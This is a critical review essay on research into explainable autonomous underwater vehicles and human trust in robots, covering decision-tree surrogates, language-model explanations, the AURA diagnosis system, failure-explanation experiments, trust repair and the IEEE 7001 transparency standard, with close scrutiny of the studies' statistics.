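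The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted repeated ratings as if they came from different people. Each participant rated three videos, which makes 63 ratings, and the published averages combine the ratings across videos. Someone who rates the first video generously will probably do the same with the next, so treating seven people's 21 ratings as if they came from 21 people makes chance differences look significant. This may not be the full explanation, because a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a statistic of only about 5 or 6 even for 63 separate ratings. A test based on ranks can give a different result from this estimate, but the gap here is large.

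The follow-up tests were also one-tailed, so they tested for a difference in one direction only. That is appropriate when researchers have good reason to predict the direction, but the song study would have given them reason to predict that the detailed style would do better.

In their 2020 paper on mental models, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues described their result more modestly, writing that explanations "marginally improved" operators' understanding. Even that claim is too strong, because the experiment had no comparison group that received no explanations. Giving several brief reasons remains a sensible default for specialists, since they take little time to read and keep the alternatives in view, but the experiment gives only weak evidence for preferring them.

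### Learning the reasons from data

The speak-aloud tree also has a practical weakness, because a company that keeps adding behaviours to its vehicles must keep bringing the expert back. Konstantinos Gavriilidis, one of Hastie's doctoral students, worked with SeeByte on learning the tree from the vehicle's data.

*Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) describes software that monitors a vehicle's messages and learns a decision tree linking conditions to behaviours. When the vehicle changes behaviour, the software finds the matching path through the tree and reduces it to a behaviour, a cause and a time. For example, the behaviour might be "obstacle avoidance" and the cause "obstacle found". A language generator then turns this into a sentence. The paper reports encouraging results from early simulations but gives no figures.

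*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) tested surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate a more complicated system. The researchers recorded ten simulated missions and trained several surrogates to predict which of six behaviours a vehicle was performing, given five facts such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. A decision tree was right 89.8% of the time, practically the same as a neural network, so they chose the tree because a person can read it. Their initial map of the vehicle's decisions still came from an interview with a specialist at SeeByte.

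In a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, accuracy rose to 99%, but the trial was easier than the simulations. *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*, a project page from the Scottish Research Partnership in Engineering (SRPE), acknowledges that the trial used only a subset of the simulated objectives. The trial left out holding position, a behaviour that had caused some of the earlier errors. The surface vehicles also did not have to send their data through water.

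Accuracy here means naming the right behaviour, not giving the right reason for it. Gavriilidis and colleagues extracted reasons by reading the tree's path and by calculating Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The two methods sometimes disagreed. For a vessel heading to its launch point, the tree used three facts, while the Shapley values identified one, the current objective, as the main contributor. Neither method shows what the autonomy software used. In another example, the surrogate gave a false explanation because one of its inputs had not yet updated when a survey started. The researchers suspected that the five facts omitted some internal state of the vehicle. They left a formal test with users for later.

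### Language models and the operator's part

Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*. They trained three open language models to explain a simulated vehicle's behaviour from a list of its current states, and compared three kinds of explanation. A causal explanation gives the reason for the present behaviour, a counterfactual one describes what would happen if something changed, and a contrastive one explains why the vehicle is doing one thing rather than another.

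Twenty-one people from robotics companies and universities watched videos and answered three-option questions. They were right 76.19% of the time with causal explanations, 69.84% with contrastive ones and 59.67% with counterfactual ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This is a better measure than the 2018 self-ratings because the answers could be marked right or wrong. But again no group went without explanations, and participants could see the vehicle in the video, so they might have done better than guessing even without an explanation.

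The ranking of the three kinds is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to 48, 44 and 37 correct answers out of 62 or 63, so causal explanations led contrastive ones by only four answers. Causal explanations appeared as captions, whereas participants had to select a question to get the other two, so convenience may explain some of the lead. The mix of questions also seems to have varied. Causal explanations produced 100% accuracy on the vehicle's decisions but only 46.66% on where things were, for which contrastive explanations reached 77.77%. It makes sense that different questions need different explanations, but some of these figures rest on very few answers. The 36.36% for contrastive explanations on the vehicle's internal state fits four correct out of 11. In the record of his doctoral thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, Gavriilidis (2025) wrote that the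 work identified the styles that "most significantly enhance situational awareness", which is more than these numbers can support.

A second test compared text from the language models with templates written by human experts. Participants preferred the templates in 70% of choices and the models' text in 15%. Each choice offered two templates and only one model text, which favoured the templates. When participants preferred one kind over the other, they chose templates about 82% of the time, compared with the 67% or so expected from random choice. The preference therefore looks real but smaller than the 70% and 15% suggest. The templates followed the 2018 advice, with many reasons and low to medium detail, while the models had learned from examples written by GPT-3.5. Both GPT-3.5 and the trained models, which had seven billion parameters each, are far behind current models, so the result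 is better evidence of what specialists like to read than of what language models can now write.

Recent work at Heriot-Watt gives the operator a larger part in finding the cause of a fault. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) presents AURA, which helps an operator diagnose faults in a tethered underwater vehicle. Its authors all belong to the university's School of Engineering and Physical Sciences and do not include Hastie, so the work is related to her group's research but does not continue it.

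AURA runs a simulated copy of the vehicle alongside the real one and raises an alarm when the two differ more than they normally do. One language model describes the discrepancy in words. A second, larger one searches technical sources, proposes causes and discusses them with the operator, who may know things that the sensors cannot detect. Once the operator confirms a diagnosis, AURA stores the case and retrieves it when something similar happens. Like the speak-aloud method, this captures an expert's knowledge, but one fault at a time, and it can continue after the system enters service.

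Buchholz and colleagues tested AURA in a water tank on three classes of fault, with five repetitions of each. With five earlier cases in its memory, AURA needed an average of 1.8 dialogue turns to reach a diagnosis, down from 6.2 with an empty memory. The specificity of its first description rose from 2.7 to 4.8 out of 5. However, one expert gave all the scores, and the scoring guide reserved a 3 for descriptions that drew on stored cases, which favoured the system with a memory. A discussion could end once the operator was more than 90% confident in an agreed cause, so a system that quickly persuaded its operator of a wrong diagnosis would also score well on the number of turns.

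## Trust, robot failure and transparency

An operator who discusses a fault with a system like AURA has to decide how far to trust its proposals. Hastie's group had begun studying trust itself before the Hub's own experiments. Their 2017 paper *Trust Triggers* compared a multimodal command and control interface for an AUV with a language-only reporting system. People had a clearer mental model with the multimodal interface.

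The link between clearer mental models and higher trust could run in either direction, since people who already trust a vehicle may be more willing to say they understand it. The paper also found that certain events, such as anomalous sensor readings, noticeably changed how much people trusted the vehicle, and the researchers judged these changes appropriate.

### A robot head in the control room

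Hub researchers also tried to build trust through an intermediary. An operator may have to supervise a team of drones and wheeled robots, which are not designed to be sociable. Hastie and colleagues therefore proposed a "mediator robot" that would sit beside the operator and handle communication with the robots. They used a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto it from behind.

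In 2019 they tested whether people's trust in the Furhat depended on how much control they kept. The 25 participants from the university campus had three minutes before an evacuation to locate a simulated emergency on an oil rig, resolve it and assess the damage. Each participant did this twice. With high control, they chose which robots to send and where. With low control, they agreed to each step the Furhat proposed, such as sending a wheeled robot to the east tower. A hidden person helped run the dialogue, following a fixed sequence of steps.

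After each attempt, participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire. Their answers did not differ significantly overall between high and low control. When the researchers grouped participants by the version they used first, answers differed on one item, the percentage of the time they expected the mediator to make errors. The median was 20% for people who started with high control and 10% for those who started with low control. Hastie and colleagues concluded from this that people were more likely to have higher trust overall if they began by handing over control.

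One item is very little to support that conclusion. If order made no difference at all, each test at the 5% level would still have a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

Answers to a trust questionnaire tend to be correlated, so the tests are not fully independent and the true figure is probably lower. Even so, one significant item out of 14 is about what chance would produce.

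The published statistic of 429.5 is also a problem, because the test ranks the answers from lowest to highest and the ranks from 1 to 25 add up to only 325. The researchers must have ranked more than 25 answers, most likely all 50 from the two attempts. That would count every participant twice, the same mistake that seems to have inflated the results of the 2018 experiment on explanation styles.

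In a later experiment that varied the mediator's appearance, Robb, Lopes and colleagues (2023, *Seeing eye to eye*) had 31 people, nearly all students, manage a simulated offshore fire once with the Furhat robot and once with a smart speaker that used the same voice. Mean trust on the 14-item questionnaire was almost the same, at 83.6 out of 100 for the robot and 83.0 for the speaker. But when asked which assistant they would trust more in an emergency, 17 participants chose the robot, seven the speaker and seven neither.

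The paper reports this preference as significant (p = 0.04), but the test compared the answers with an even three-way split. Comparing the 17 directly with the seven gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence that people trusted the robot more than the speaker is borderline. Participants answered the robot's requests for decisions slightly faster than the speaker's (median 4.4 seconds against 5.0). Some thought one assistant was quicker or understood them better, although the same hidden person and software ran both.

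This last detail is a reason for caution about using a face to raise trust. A friendlier mediator does not make the robots on the rig more reliable, yet the researchers acknowledged that trust in the mediator might carry over to the robots.

### Five ways to explain a failure

The group's most useful trust experiment examined what a robot's explanation should contain after a failed mission. For *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb and colleagues adapted their explanations from research on household robots. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) had distinguished three parts of an explanation: the action (what the robot failed to do), the history (what it had done beforehand) and the context (the circumstance behind the failure).

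Robb and colleagues recruited lay people online and analysed 238 sets of responses. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five types of explanation, an average of about 48 people per type. Everyone watched seven videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a gas site. Two videos of successful missions served as practice, and the other five, shown in random order, ended in failure.

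After each video, participants picked what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The researchers measured how far accuracy and confidence changed between the two answers. In one video the robot had a low battery, and the explanations ran roughly as follows:

| Type | Explanation of the low-battery failure | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
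|---|---|---|---|
| Control | My goal was to get from A to B. | Little | Little |
| Action | I could not follow my planned path. | Slightly down, not significant | Little |
| Action and history | I set off, slowed to a stop and could not go on. | Slightly down, not significant | Up |
| Action and context | I could not get there because I had been working hard and was low on power. | Up | Up |
| Action, history and context | I set off, then stopped because I had been working hard and was low on power, so I could not go on. | Up | Up |

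The improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, because the context often contains the answer. Someone who has just read that the robot was low on power only has to find "low battery" in the list. The result therefore mainly shows that people read the explanation and believed it. The explanations were correct here because the researchers wrote each one to match a fault they had chosen. A real robot can misdiagnose its own fault, and people would presumably have been just as persuaded by a clear statement of the wrong cause.

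In a harder task, Das and colleagues asked participants to identify both the cause and a solution when a simulated robot failed to move an object in a kitchen. Explanations that included both context and history helped most with each. Finding a solution is closer to an operator's job, because an operator who knows that a battery is low must still decide whether to wait, send another robot or end the mission.

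People who read the history without the context became significantly more confident than the control group, though they were no better at identifying the fault. Robb and colleagues warned that this misplaced confidence could have serious consequences in real operations. Perhaps participants took the explanation as confirmation of their first guess, because it repeated what they had just watched the robot do, which was set off, slow down and stop.

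An operator following a dot on a chart would not have seen all that, so history could be more useful offshore than it was in this experiment. Some of the extra confidence may also have been justified. The researchers reported how much confidence changed but not how high it was, and a person who was right but hesitant beforehand ought to become more confident. Still, the result shows that an operator's growing certainty is weak evidence that an explanation has worked.

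Trust was highest with the full explanation, which scored significantly above the control and the bare statement of the action. No other difference between types was significant. Robb and colleagues wrote that history increases trust as long as the explanation also includes context, but the full explanation did not score significantly higher than the one with context alone, as that claim would require. The safer reading is that a full explanation produced more trust than almost no explanation.

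The wording may also have helped. "I had been working hard" offers an excuse as well as a cause, and it invites sympathy, which a battery percentage would not. The experiment would be worth repeating with plainer language, particularly for professional operators, who may prefer a shorter explanation.

It is also unclear whether the higher trust was deserved. Every group saw the same robot fail the same five missions, so the differences in trust did not reflect differences in performance. Someone who knows the cause was a flat battery could reasonably trust the robot more than someone who saw it stop for no apparent reason, because a battery is easy to recharge. But they should be wary of sending it on another long mission straight away. A general trust score cannot separate these judgements. Asking participants which missions they would give the robot next would have been a better test.

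### Losing trust and getting it back

Robb and colleagues also said they could "confidently state" that explanations help rebuild trust after an error. Their experiment did not test this directly, because they measured trust in the robot only once, after all the failures. The full explanation might have helped trust recover, or it might have prevented some of the loss.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025) describes an experiment that measured the same people's trust in a robot several times to track how it changed. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one. The robot then apologised, which made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability and capabilities.

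Studies that measure trust repeatedly still need a comparison group, because trust can recover without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Successful runs after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability without an apology or explanation. The bets are a more convincing measure than a questionnaire because participants could lose money by trusting the robot too much.

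The reason given for a failure also affects how well trust recovers. *Trust violations due to error or choice* reports an experiment in which a virtual human or robot partner led participants along a route and was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness measured. Explaining it as a choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, leaving its perceived benevolence and integrity damaged.

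This could be important for AUVs because Neptune lets them decide to depart from the plan. An operator may forgive a vehicle that missed a target because its sonar failed, but not one that skipped the target to save time. Explaining that decision honestly might leave the operator with less trust in the vehicle, which would be reasonable if they needed that target.

Hastie's group later studied repeated failures. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which a robot's words did not match its non-verbal behaviour. Trust fell significantly further when the robot broke a promise than when it gave a general apology. Robots should therefore avoid promising that a fault will not recur unless it is certain to be fixed.

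*Transparency in HRI* (Nesset, Robb and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the group, examined robot errors outside the offshore setting. The robot assessed people arriving at a hospital with suspected Covid-19. Its errors affected trust, but the effect depended on how transparent the interaction was. High transparency also led participants to make better-informed decisions about their health.

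The University of Edinburgh lists *Transparency in HRI* among the Hub's outputs, but a hospital patient meets the robot once and decides about their own care, whereas an offshore operator supervises a distant machine for hours and is responsible for its mission. The measure is more transferable. Looking at the decisions people make gets closer to measuring appropriate trust than asking how much trust they feel.

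### A standard for transparency

If transparency affects decisions, buyers and regulators need a way to tell how transparent a robot is. Hastie contributed to one attempt at this, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper with 13 authors including Hastie, described the draft. IEEE approved the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It is an active standard.

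Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* lists 21 authors, including Hastie. The credit belongs to the standard's working group, whose chair was Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol. IEEE authorised the project in December 2016, before the Hub began.

The draft defines transparency as giving someone honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to them. It covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system receives a separate score for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable).

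For users of robots, the paper summarises the draft levels as follows:

- **Level 1:** a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances.
- **Level 2:** an interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a written manual.
- **Level 3:** a function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech.
- **Level 4:** a function that answers "what would you do if...?"

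The draft did not define level 5 for users. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide one without the lower ones.

The inspection robot with the low battery illustrates level 3. The robot stops halfway across the site, and the operator on shore asks why. The answer "I could not follow my planned path" leaves out the cause, so it does not meet the draft's definition of transparency. Adding the history, as in "I set off, slowed to a stop and could not go on", still leaves out the battery. An answer that mentions the low battery would qualify, provided that the battery really was the reason. On this reading, the explanation that made people more confident without making them more accurate would not meet the standard.

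MIRIAM's answers to "why" questions also look like level 3, but the honesty requirement means an assessor would need some evidence that the expert's reasons behind them match what the software does. Level 4 would help an operator more before a fault occurs, because asking what the robot would do if its battery ran low far from its charging point could reveal a bad plan in time to change it.

For accident investigators, the levels are cumulative and concern the data the robot records. At level 2, the robot keeps a timestamped log of its sensor readings, commands and movements, which should show the battery running down. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, such as continuing the inspection instead of turning back, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. The standard scores the groups separately because a robot could explain itself well to its operator and still keep no log.

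The scores give little indication of whether a system is transparent enough for a particular job. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a suitable user manual could comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore considered it misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its score for each group. They recommended an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs, and expected safety-critical systems to need higher levels.

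Each test also checks only whether a feature is present. An assessor can confirm that a robot answers "why" questions without finding out whether operators understand the answers or whether the answers help them make better decisions. Winfield and colleagues knew that explanations might not help. They listed the question of when transparency leads to over-confidence as one of the difficulties of drafting the standard, and cited research in which explanations had made people too confident in a model.
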